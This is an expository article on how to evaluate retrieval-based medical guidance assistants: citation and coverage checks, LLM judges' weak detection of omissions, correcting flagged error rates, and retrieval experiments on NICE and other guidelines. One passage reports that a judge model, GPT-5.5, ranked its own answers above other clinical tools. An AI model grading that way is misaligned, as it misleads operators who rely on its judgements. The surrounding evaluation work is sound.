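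**Citation checking** tests whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it. The software extracts the sentence, fetches the document and asks a judge to compare them. Seo and colleagues did this for assistants that search the open web and could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. An operator with a fixed corpus already holds the documents, but the check must use the edition that the assistant cited.

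*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* notes that whole sentences are difficult to judge because one sentence may contain several claims and the cited document may support only some of them. Citation checking also skips sentences that have no citation, and it cannot establish that the model used the cited document to write the sentence, the problem Wallat and colleagues found.

### When the search returns the wrong passage

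The search behind the earlier tesmarol answer returned only the superseded edition, so the answer allowed 12 weeks when the current limit is 6. Its support score would still be 100%. Span marking would also miss the error because it uses the same passage. Coverage could be perfect too if a model drew up the list of required items from that passage.

To test the answer against the whole corpus, the operator first needs a record of which pages are current, because without one, a checker that searches the corpus will find support for both limits. An expert can then choose the current passages that answer each test question and list the items those passages require. The checker compares the assistant's claims with the expert's passages instead of the retrieved ones, and in this case it would find that the answer contradicts the 6-week limit.

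An operator can use the same list to measure the search. *Search for Coverage* (2026) counts the share of required items that appear in the top ten retrieved passages. Suppose the search for the earlier tesmarol question had returned five of the six items, all except the time limit. Coverage would be 83% for the retrieved passages, compared with 67% for the answer. The operator would know that the search missed the time limit and the model dropped the kidney exception, two faults that need different repairs. For this reason, the software package *ragR* (2026) reports retrieval and answer scores side by side.

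Live questions have no expert-chosen passages, so the checker can instead run a new search of the current corpus for each claim, as the automatic version of FActScore does with Wikipedia. A search for "tesmarol for up to 12 weeks" has a good chance of finding the current limit even if a search for the original question did not. But failing to find support doesn't prove that the corpus contains none. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that people had labelled unsupported, 10% of the labels were wrong, typically because the annotators had missed the fact on the subject's own Wikipedia page, though in one case it was on another page.

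Published evaluations often omit these tests. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 health-care studies from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 47 evaluated the search separately, 41 checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the output, and 9 tested how the system handled conflicting evidence. A study that reports only the quality of final answers cannot show whether a fault came from the search or the model.

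### A checking programme

An operator needs to check an assistant before launch, after every change and while people are using it. Zhao and colleagues list checks for each stage, from tests on fixed questions to monitoring after launch. They present the list as considerations drawn from gaps in the literature, not as a validated checklist. Only three of their 157 studies included real-world deployment or monitoring after launch, so there is little direct evidence about which combination of checks works best.

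The programme starts with an expert writing test questions. For each one, the expert lists what the answer must include, the current passages that support it, and any warning that the answer should fail for omitting. Some questions should fall just outside the guidance, such as one about tesmarol for a 15-year-old, to test whether the assistant also abstains when it should. Others should require combining a rule from one page with an exception from another.

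Software can generate questions with less effort. For a chatbot about high blood pressure, *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* (Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to expand 315 question-and-answer records, based on conversations with physicians, to 1,473. The team then generated a test set with Ragas, settled on 21 questions and reviewed them all by hand. The generator can write questions that combine several documents, which is useful for testing exceptions. But it builds each question from material in the corpus, so it tends to produce questions the corpus can answer, and experts still need to supply questions the corpus can't answer.

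The operator then runs the whole test after every change to the model, the prompt, the search settings or the corpus. It should compare results question by question as well as on average. An average support score of 90% could mean that one claim in ten is unsupported in every answer, or that one answer in ten is entirely unsupported. A change that improves the average may also remove the kidney warning from an answer that used to include it.

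Experts also need to read a sample of real answers, because users ask questions that the test writers did not expect. A random sample lets the operator estimate how common a fault is. If reviewers read 300 random answers and find no dangerous errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Reviewers can read extra answers on high-risk topics, but the operator should leave those out of the estimate because they are not typical.

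Two experts should grade some of the same answers independently, to test whether the grading rules are clear. Min and colleagues did this for 10% of their data and found 88% to 96% agreement, depending on the model. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluation reported how well the graders agreed. The answers that both experts grade can also be used to measure how often the automatic judge is wrong.

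After launch, claim checking and span marking can run on live answers because they need only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Coverage is harder to monitor. A model can draft a list of required items from the retrieved passages, but the list will lack anything the search missed. User complaints are also a weak guide to omissions, because someone who never saw a warning has no reason to report it missing. Zhao and colleagues recommend logging incidents, tracking versions, repeating the retrieval and evidence checks periodically, and deciding in advance which results should trigger a return to an earlier version of the system.

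The operator has to retest the assistant whenever the guidance is revised, even if the software stays the same. When the tesmarol limit falls from 12 weeks to 6, for example, the correct new answer would be wrong according to the old answer key, so experts have to update the key first. The operator then reruns every question, including those on other subjects, because new pages can displace old ones in the search results. The test should include at least one question directly about the 12-week course, to check that the assistant no longer answers from the superseded page.

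## How well the checkers work

A checker's **detection rate** is the share of flawed answers it flags, and its **false alarm rate** is the share of sound answers it flags. An operator needs both figures, because a checker that flags every answer has a perfect detection rate. In tests so far, language-model judges have been fairly good at detecting additions and changes to the guidance but poor at detecting omissions.

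### A test with planted omissions

The most detailed test of omission detection is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues (August 2026). It concerns AI scribes, which write a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. The transcript serves as the source and the note as the answer.

Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. They could not rely on clinicians' notes as written, because all 98 that they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. They had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited the list. On consultations whose facts people had already written down, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts. The team used the lists to correct the clinicians' notes, then made copies with one planted error each.

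Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models approved only 71, usually because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The team discarded the failures and also built some pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note. The finished set has 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main evaluation used 495 of these pairs.

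The eight basic judge designs combined three choices: whether to check faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether to request a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to use one reply or combine eight.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Chance is 0.50. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A Gemini model given two of the eight prompts showed the same gap.

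In practice, a checker has no clean version of the same note for comparison, and checkers did worse when they judged notes singly. One design flagged 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

#### What failed and what helped

Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness improved the paired score on omissions by about 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Combining eight replies added about 0.04. None of these choices produced a usable detector. Rewording the prompt helped little. Deleting a line in one judge's prompt that omissions were not errors slightly lowered its score. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the score, but only to 0.56.

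The team also tried an optimiser, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best rewrite for one checker gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 new ones. An operator who tunes a checker's prompt should therefore test it on answers not used in the tuning.

Listing the facts and checking each one worked better. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model call extracts facts from the transcript, another removes weak ones and grades the rest by severity, and further calls check whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

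An early run of the optimiser had independently produced a single prompt with the same strategy. The prompt did poorly when the judge ran without a reasoning budget. With one, it caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but returned only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows where to look.

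| Checker | Planted omissions caught | Clean notes flagged | Omissions caught in real scribe notes | Cleared real notes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of the eight basic designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

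Detection also depends on how the software combines those verdicts. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because an omission removes only one fact out of about 38. On a held-out part of the test, a cut-off on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. Both had a false alarm rate of 2.1%. An operator who monitors only average coverage could easily overlook a missing contraindication.

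Both methods did poorly when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. The pipeline's coverage score was also worse than the basic judges at spotting added or altered content, since an invented sentence does not remove any required fact. An operator who uses such a pipeline needs a separate faithfulness check.

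#### How far the result carries

Composo, which sells evaluation tools, conducted the study and designed the pipeline. The physician who checked the results is also an author. He reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had made which judgement, and sided with the pipeline in all ten, but ten cases chosen from disagreements are weak evidence of overall accuracy. The team released its benchmark, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat most of the work.

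The omission labels have no outside check. They show that a fact in the transcript is missing from the note, but a good doctor may leave some facts out on purpose. The main figures also come from one family of judge models. With a plain prompt, the Gemini judge caught about 20% of omissions, with false alarm rates below 4%. Detection on single notes therefore depends on the model and may improve with newer ones.

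Applying these results to guidance is an inference. Most of the medically important facts in a consultation belong in its note, but most of a guideline is irrelevant to any one question. A checker would first have to work out which conditions apply to the reader, which could make omissions harder to detect. But a guideline stays the same from one question to the next, so experts could list its critical warnings once and reuse the list. A scribe company would need a new list for each consultation.

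### Other tests of completeness

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found a similar weakness when models judged answers to patients' questions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges with several kinds of scoring guide. They measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance.

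Clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judge would have saved them almost no work. Adding worked examples to the best judge's prompt raised the share of incomplete answers it flagged from 68% to 84%. But its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, because it also flagged more complete answers.

Even when the judge was right to flag an answer, its reason was often wrong. When the judge and the clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they identified the same gap only about a quarter of the time, and in 30% of cases their reasons had nothing in common. In one example, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Software that rewrote the answer to fix what the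 judge flagged would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

These judges had a harder task than a checker with a guideline, because they had to determine what a patient needed without a source document. The reference standard is also imperfect. For one of the two datasets, DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply criteria that clinicians had written, and another model compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. DeLucia and colleagues excluded one set of high scores, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, because the judges had used nearly the same procedure as the model that set the standard.

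AbsenceBench, the test of deleted lines described earlier, requires no medical judgement. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best average score was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 more tokens per task.

Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost exception may be especially hard for them to detect. Current models may score higher, but Fox and colleagues found the same gap between detecting added and missing content in judges they tested in 2026.

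*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a small study of rare-disease case reports, suggests the opposite. A judge's and a clinician's omission scores were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale in 26 of 30 comparisons, covering 10 hospital cases. A judge that gave every report an 8 would meet that standard whenever the clinician's score was between 6 and 10, so the result is weak evidence that the judge can find a particular omission.

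### Agreement with experts

Most studies validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that reported agreement rates and found a range of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as agreement. For example, one judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

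A checker can also have a high rate of simple agreement and still be useless. If 5% of answers are flawed, a judge that approves every answer agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time but catches none of the flaws. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one study in the same review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when checking ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. An operator needs a judge that works on the altered cases, because those resemble distortions.

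Judges can also favour particular systems. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked specialists and three leading models to compare answers from the same clinical tools. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' judgements gave −0.07, so their errors did not cancel out.

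*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared how two clinicians and four judges assessed whether answers to 50 items expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. When judges grade abstention, their agreement therefore doesn't show that they are right, since they may all excuse the same overconfident answer.

#### Does agreement fall as systems improve?

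*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, 2026) compares four versions of an assistant for patients recovering from surgery. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the faithfulness of 150 answers from each version. The researchers compared its scores with one clinician's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the answers in the same order.

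| Version of the assistant | Clinician's average faithfulness score (out of 5) | Correlation between judge and clinician |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic model | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| Model with extra training | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Model with retrieval | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| Model with both | 4.7 | 0.73 |

The errors that remain in better answers may be subtler and harder for the judge to detect. But the correlation could also fall without the judge getting any worse. The basic model's scores varied widely, so the judge could reach a high correlation by separating very good answers from very bad ones. Most answers from the best version scored close to 5, which left few large differences to rank. The judge's average scores stayed within 0.1 of the clinician's for all four versions.

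The correlation for the judge's separate hallucination scores was lowest, at 0.73, for the model with extra training and was 0.81 for the version with both improvements, so it did not decline steadily either. The study is good evidence that operators should revalidate a judge after improving an assistant, but weaker evidence that judges get worse as assistants get better.

### A metric with the wrong source

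A checker can make consistent errors because its designers gave it the wrong text to check against. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three models write 4,500 plain-language summaries of synthetic menstrual health records. In one set-up, the models retrieved lay definitions of medical terms and were told to use them. The faithfulness metric compared each claim only with the patient's record, so when a summary correctly explained heart rate variability from a retrieved definition, the metric marked the explanation as unsupported.

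Ayadi and colleagues changed the metric to accept support from either the record or the retrieved text, and measured violations fell substantially for all three models. GPT-4o's corrected rate was 15.2% with retrieval and 18.6% without it. An operator could make the same mistake by checking an answer only against a guideline when the assistant also searched a glossary.

Wording affected the accuracy of two other metrics in the study. One counted any mention of pregnancy as an unsupported diagnosis, even in an explanation of fertility. After the researchers excluded those mentions, the rate of unsupported diagnoses was 0.6% or less everywhere. The omission metric looked for direct statements of each value in the record and could miss information that a model had expressed more loosely. Ayadi and colleagues found these problems by inspecting the output, but had no human ratings to check the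 corrected metrics against.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a checker flags 5% of an assistant's answers, the true share of flawed answers could be higher, because the checker misses some, or lower, because some flags are false alarms. An operator who knows both error rates can estimate the true share with a short calculation.

Let *t* be the true rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. The checker flags a share *D* of the flawed answers and a share *F* of the sound ones, so

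$$\text{flagged rate}=tD+(1-t)F$$

Solving for *t* gives

$$t=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-F}{D-F}$$

With 5% flagged and the figures for the pipeline that Fox and colleagues built, this is

$$t=\frac{0.05-0.027}{0.246-0.027}\approx 0.105$$

The true rate is about 10.5%, roughly twice the flagged rate. For 1,000 answers, the breakdown is as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
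| Flawed answers | 26 | 79 | 105 |
| Sound answers | 24 | 871 | 895 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Almost half the flags are false alarms, and three-quarters of the flawed answers have no flag. Correcting every flagged answer would still leave 79 flawed ones in use.

#### How uncertain the correction is

The calculation divides by *D* − *F*, which is only 0.219 here, so it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about 4.6. If the 5% comes from 1,000 answers, the underlying flagged rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.4% because of sampling error. The corrected rate then ranges from about 4% to 17%, even if the operator knows the checker's error rates exactly.

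Those rates are uncertain too. The pipeline flagged 3 of 112 clean notes, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 0.9% to 7.6%. At 0.9%, the corrected rate would be 17%. At 7.6%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could account for every flag. The formula also gives a negative number for the single prompt, because its false alarm rate of 6.2% is above the 5% flagged.

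Testing the checker on more sound answers would make the corrected rate more precise. If it raised 27 false alarms on 1,000 sound answers, the interval for the false alarm rate would narrow to about 1.9% to 3.9%, and the corrected rate would range from about 5% to 14%, assuming the other figures were exact.

#### Why the rates do not transfer

The formula works only if the checker performs on live answers as it did in testing. Fox and colleagues tried their checkers on 261 notes from commercial scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 45 of those 87 notes and 39 of the other 174, which together make up 32% of all the notes.

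Putting that 32% into the formula with the pipeline's original error rates gives an impossible true rate of about 135%, while the panel found omissions in 33% of the notes. Real notes lacked more of the listed facts than the planted notes did, an average of 2.0 compared with 1.1, so there was more for the pipeline to flag. Some of the extra false alarms may also have been real omissions that the panel missed.

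The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. In the planted test, the pipeline caught 39.7% of critical omissions but none of those whose content was restated elsewhere. If an assistant mostly drops minor details, the pipeline will catch a smaller share of its omissions than average, and the correction will understate how common they are.

A cut-off that works on planted errors can also fail on real notes. The single prompt flagged any note scoring below 10, which worked in the planted test because over 90% of clean notes scored exactly 10, but only 56% of the cleared real notes did. After the team chose a new cut-off for real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. An operator should therefore measure a checker's error rates on its own assistant's answers, and again after changing the model or the guidance.

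### Combining experts with a judge

If experts are already reading a random sample of answers, the operator can use **prediction-powered inference**. The judge scores every answer, and the experts' sample shows how far its flagged rate is from the truth:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{judge's rate on all answers}+\left(\text{experts' rate on the sample}-\text{judge's rate on the sample}\right)$$

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 10,000 answers. Experts read a random 500 of them and find flaws in 55 (11%), while the judge flags 30 of the same 500 (6%). The estimated share of flawed answers among all 10,000 is 5% + (11% − 6%) = 10%. This is lower than the experts' 11% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample also contained a larger share of flawed answers.

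This method needs no error rates from another study. A poor judge does not bias the estimate as long as the sample is random and the experts are right, but it adds little information. With the pipeline's error rates and a true rate of 10.5%, the basic formula gives a slightly less precise estimate than the experts' sample alone.

A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. With the pipeline as the judge, 500 expert readings would then be about as informative as 550 without a judge. If the judge caught 90% of flawed answers with the same false alarm rate, the 500 readings would be as informative as nearly 1,600. These figures assume the judge has scored a very large number of answers. Current judges may therefore save experts much less reading for omissions than their low price suggests.

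### Looking for rare errors

The sample of 300 answers described earlier, with no dangerous errors found, still allows a true rate of nearly 1%. A service that gives 100,000 answers a month could be giving almost 1,000 dangerous ones. As a rule of thumb, when reviewers find no errors in *n* random answers, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*:

| Random answers read, with no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch one in three |
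|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The last column is realistic for some kinds of review. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and other errors. Other studies report that people catch up to 92% of errors, depending on the task and on whether they have the source. Giving reviewers the relevant guidance and a list of required warnings should therefore make the same sample more informative.

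An operator can find errors faster by reading more of the flagged answers. In the example of 1,000 answers above, about half of the flagged answers are flawed, compared with 8% of the others. But most of the flawed answers are unflagged, because the unflagged group is much larger. Reviewers should therefore sample from both groups, since reading only flagged answers would not reveal the errors the checker misses. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator should weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers.

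### How much evaluation practice varies

Published studies rarely give readers enough information to make these corrections, and they often use the same name for different measures. The review by Zhao and colleagues includes 41 health-care studies that checked answers against the retrieved evidence. Of these, 20 judged whole answers, 17 checked individual claims or statements, and 21 checked citations or sources; some used more than one method. An answer with one unsupported sentence in ten might pass when judged as a whole but score 90% when checked sentence by sentence.

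Of the 157 studies in the review, 41 used language-model judges, and only 15 of those reported any step to control the judge's bias. Safety results are also hard to compare, because studies defined safety differently. Of the 45 studies that formally assessed it, 22 mainly used broad ratings of safety, harm or clinical risk. Ten looked at specific clinical consequences, such as a missed contraindication or a patient sent to the wrong level of care, and six treated hallucination or a mismatch with the evidence as the safety problem. An assistant that never invents anything but omits a kidney warning could do well in the studies of hallucination and badly in those of clinical consequences.

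## Experiments on finding the right passage

Experiments on the search step have produced very different results. The search in Lewis and colleagues' NICE system placed the right passage in its top ten for 99.1% of questions. But *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that the top 16 passages together supported only 33% of the statements a correct answer needed. The two teams searched different collections and got their questions in different ways, so neither figure is a general measure of how well retrieval works.

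### How a search goes wrong

A reader's words may not match the guideline's, or may match unrelated text. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search that Kim and colleagues tested returned text about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and Llama-3.1 described her in its answer. Keyword search on its own put the right NICE passage in the top ten for 88.7% of questions, and once ranked the right passage 9,908th out of 10,195. The best embedding model put the right passage in the top ten for 98.5% of questions.

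A complete answer may also be spread across several passages. In *From PDF to Evidence*, Lin and Du (2026) tried a question comparing drug treatments for two types of lung cancer. The guideline listed the treatments on separate branches of a flowchart, and the search missed the page because no single passage covered both.

Tables can lose their meaning when software cuts text at a fixed length, because a dose may end up in one passage and its column heading in another. Lin and Du avoided this by making each table row a passage and attaching the headings and caption. They tested the method on 26 guidelines with 199 questions. For questions about tables, the exact source item appeared in the top five results 75% of the time, compared with 51% when they indexed each item without its context. For questions about ordinary text, the method did worse (44% compared with 54%) because it joined several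 paragraphs into one passage. The method found the right item for only 2 of 15 flowchart questions, though they had converted the flowcharts in only one guideline. They did not test whether better retrieval led to better answers.

In a NICE recommendation on thyroid tests, the indentation shows that one instruction applies to some adults as well as to children. The model that graded the NICE system misread the indentation and marked a correct answer as partly unsupported.

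Old editions of guidance are hard to tell from new ones when searching by meaning. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an organisation changes a limit from 30 days to 60, both versions are about equally similar to a question about the limit. The search then has no basis for preferring the newer one.

Passages about other patients cause a similar problem, because guidelines repeat much of their wording across patient groups. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal when it answered without retrieval. With retrieval, it judged the level abnormal, apparently because a passage from a different context gave an upper limit of 25.

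Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested whether labels could keep such passages out. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory, and a smaller model checked each claim against five retrieved passages. The audit confirmed 59 distinct errors. With the guidelines cut into small passages, the checker caught 42 of them. It caught 43 when the team restricted the search to the right guideline, and 47 when they restricted it to the right section. The team could do this only because they had labeled each question when they wrote it. A live assistant would have to work out the section from the question, and a wrong guess would exclude the right passage from the search.

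### What eighteen experts found at each step

Kim and colleagues recruited 18 medical experts to examine a typical system one step at a time. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, and the experts made 80,502 judgements on the 800 answers.

Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each had a reference answer, which the team used as a list of "must-have" statements. People had marked these statements for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted them for the exam questions. The system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, a medical education library and clinical guidelines.

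The search was the first weak point. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, meaning they at least partly supported one must-have statement, and 31% of questions had no relevant passages in the top 16. The retrieved passages covered 40% of the must-have statements for patient questions and 26% for exam questions, whose long case descriptions left more room for search errors.

The models then chose poorly from what the search had found. A typical question had about 3.5 relevant passages, of which GPT-4o cited 1.8, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Its precision (the share of cited passages that were relevant) was 41%, and its recall (the share of relevant passages that it cited) was 49%. Llama-3.1 had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%. These figures are based on citations, so a model that used a passage without citing it would be counted as having missed it.

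With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely correct fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Llama-3.1's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of 2 answers. The share of answers containing every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points, or 5 answers, for both models. Because these differences are small and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct, the results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

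A breakdown of the must-have statements suggests why it failed. The table gives the percentage of them that appeared in the answers.

| What happened to the supporting passage | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama-3.1 without retrieval | Llama-3.1 with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The search found it and the model cited it | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| The search found it but the model did not cite it | 65.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
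| The search did not find it | 64.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

Retrieval helped when the model found and cited the right passage. Otherwise, the answers lost statements that the same model had included without retrieval, perhaps because the other passages distracted it. Those omissions would not necessarily count against a guidance assistant, which should leave out anything the retrieved text doesn't support.

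Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose evidence better. The search results depend less on the models' age, because a separate program ranked the passages. Kim and colleagues also tried keyword search and a newer embedding model on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and no search method was best on all five.

#### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

The team then tested two additions to the system. One was a filter, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on the experts' relevance labels to discard irrelevant passages. The other had the model draft an answer to the question, then used that draft as the search query. A draft is more likely than a patient's question to contain the terms that medical texts use. On one set of exam questions, the filter classified 32% of the passages found with drafts as relevant, compared with 13% of those found with the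 original questions.

Filtering and rewriting worked best together. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1 scored 67.2% without retrieval and 66.0% with 16 retrieved passages. Filtering alone raised the score to 72.0%, rewriting alone to 73.4%, and both together to 76.2%.

Across the five sets, Llama-3.1's largest gain over no retrieval was 12 percentage points. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on two harder sets but did not improve on the three where it already scored well. These figures come from the best of several settings for the number of passages, so an operator who had to fix that number in advance might gain less.

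The tests also measured only whether the model picked the right option. A model can choose the right drug from a list without mentioning who shouldn't take it. Filtering could make that omission more likely, because the trained filter kept only about 66% of the relevant passages in testing. With rewriting, a wrong draft could send the search towards passages that support the wrong answer.

### Tests on curated guidelines

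The NICE system searched a much smaller and more reliable collection, but its search test was much easier. Lewis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-Nano one passage at a time and asked it to write a question that the passage would answer. The search then had to find that passage. Every question therefore had an answer in a single known place, and the model had read the guideline's wording before writing the question. The 99.1% result shows that the search could find a specific passage, but not how often it could find a rule along with an exception from another page.

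To evaluate the answers, the team used 70 curated question-answer pairs, each based on a single guideline, and used GPT-4.1-Mini to score faithfulness. O4-Mini scored 99.5% with retrieval and 34.8% without it. GPT-4.1 scored 99.3% with retrieval.

Seven clinicians from Britain's National Health Service also graded the answers. They gave GPT-4.1 an average accuracy score of 98.7% and O4-Mini 96.6%. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of O4-Mini's as unsafe. The main reason was missing detail, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The two models had almost identical faithfulness scores despite this difference in safety, because the score could not detect omissions.

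#### A German cancer guideline

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician wrote 50 questions based on it. Each model answered with and without the guideline, so the team could compare its two sets of answers.

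Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers without being told which had used the guideline. It flagged an answer for hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specific details. The pooled hallucination rate fell from 42% without retrieval to 4% with it. On 25 further questions, the rate fell from 32% to 1%, and on 20 questions about a second guideline it fell from 40% to 4%. The search found the reference material in its top five passages 92% of the time.

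The gain in accuracy depended on the model. On a five-point scale, Mistral Small rose from 3.40 to 4.34, while GPT-5 rose from 4.18 to 4.48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hallucinations fell sharply for all five models.

Three surgeons also graded the answers. The team removed citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their expectations could have affected their scores, so Vollmer and colleagues relied more on the retrieval logs and the judge's hallucination flags. However, the judge is not fully independent evidence, because the team validated it against the same surgeons.

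#### A hospital's antibiotic guidelines

*An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) used local guidelines from Oxford University Hospitals. Antibiotic advice varies between places because the common bacteria and their drug resistance vary, so a model's general medical knowledge is a poor substitute for the local guidelines.

A small model that the hospital could run itself attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions. A model judge marked 87% of those answers fully correct, 8% partially correct and 5% incorrect. Without the guidelines, the small model got 11% fully correct, and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, got 46%.

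At least two infection specialists reviewed each of the system's answers to a separate set of human-written questions. Of the 57 questions the guidelines covered, the system gave fully correct answers to 46 (81%) and partially correct answers to 10. Some answers added wrong information, such as an unsuitable antibiotic or dose, according to EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*. The system did worse on complex cases, including patients with kidney problems. These cases may require adjusting the standard recommendation as well as finding it.

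### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the system searched | Where the questions came from | Who graded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Millions of articles and web pages, plus textbooks and guidelines | Patients and exam writers | Medical experts | Passages covered 33% of needed statements, and answers were slightly worse than without retrieval |
| Lewis and colleagues | 300 NICE guidelines | A model that saw the target passage, plus 70 curated questions | A model and seven clinicians | Right passage in the top ten 99.1% of the time, and faithfulness up to 99.5% |
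| Vollmer and colleagues | One German guideline | Specialists working from the guideline | A model and three surgeons | Hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4% |
| Eyre and colleagues | One hospital group's guidelines | Simulated questions, plus 66 written by people | A model and infection specialists | 87% and 81% of answers fully correct |

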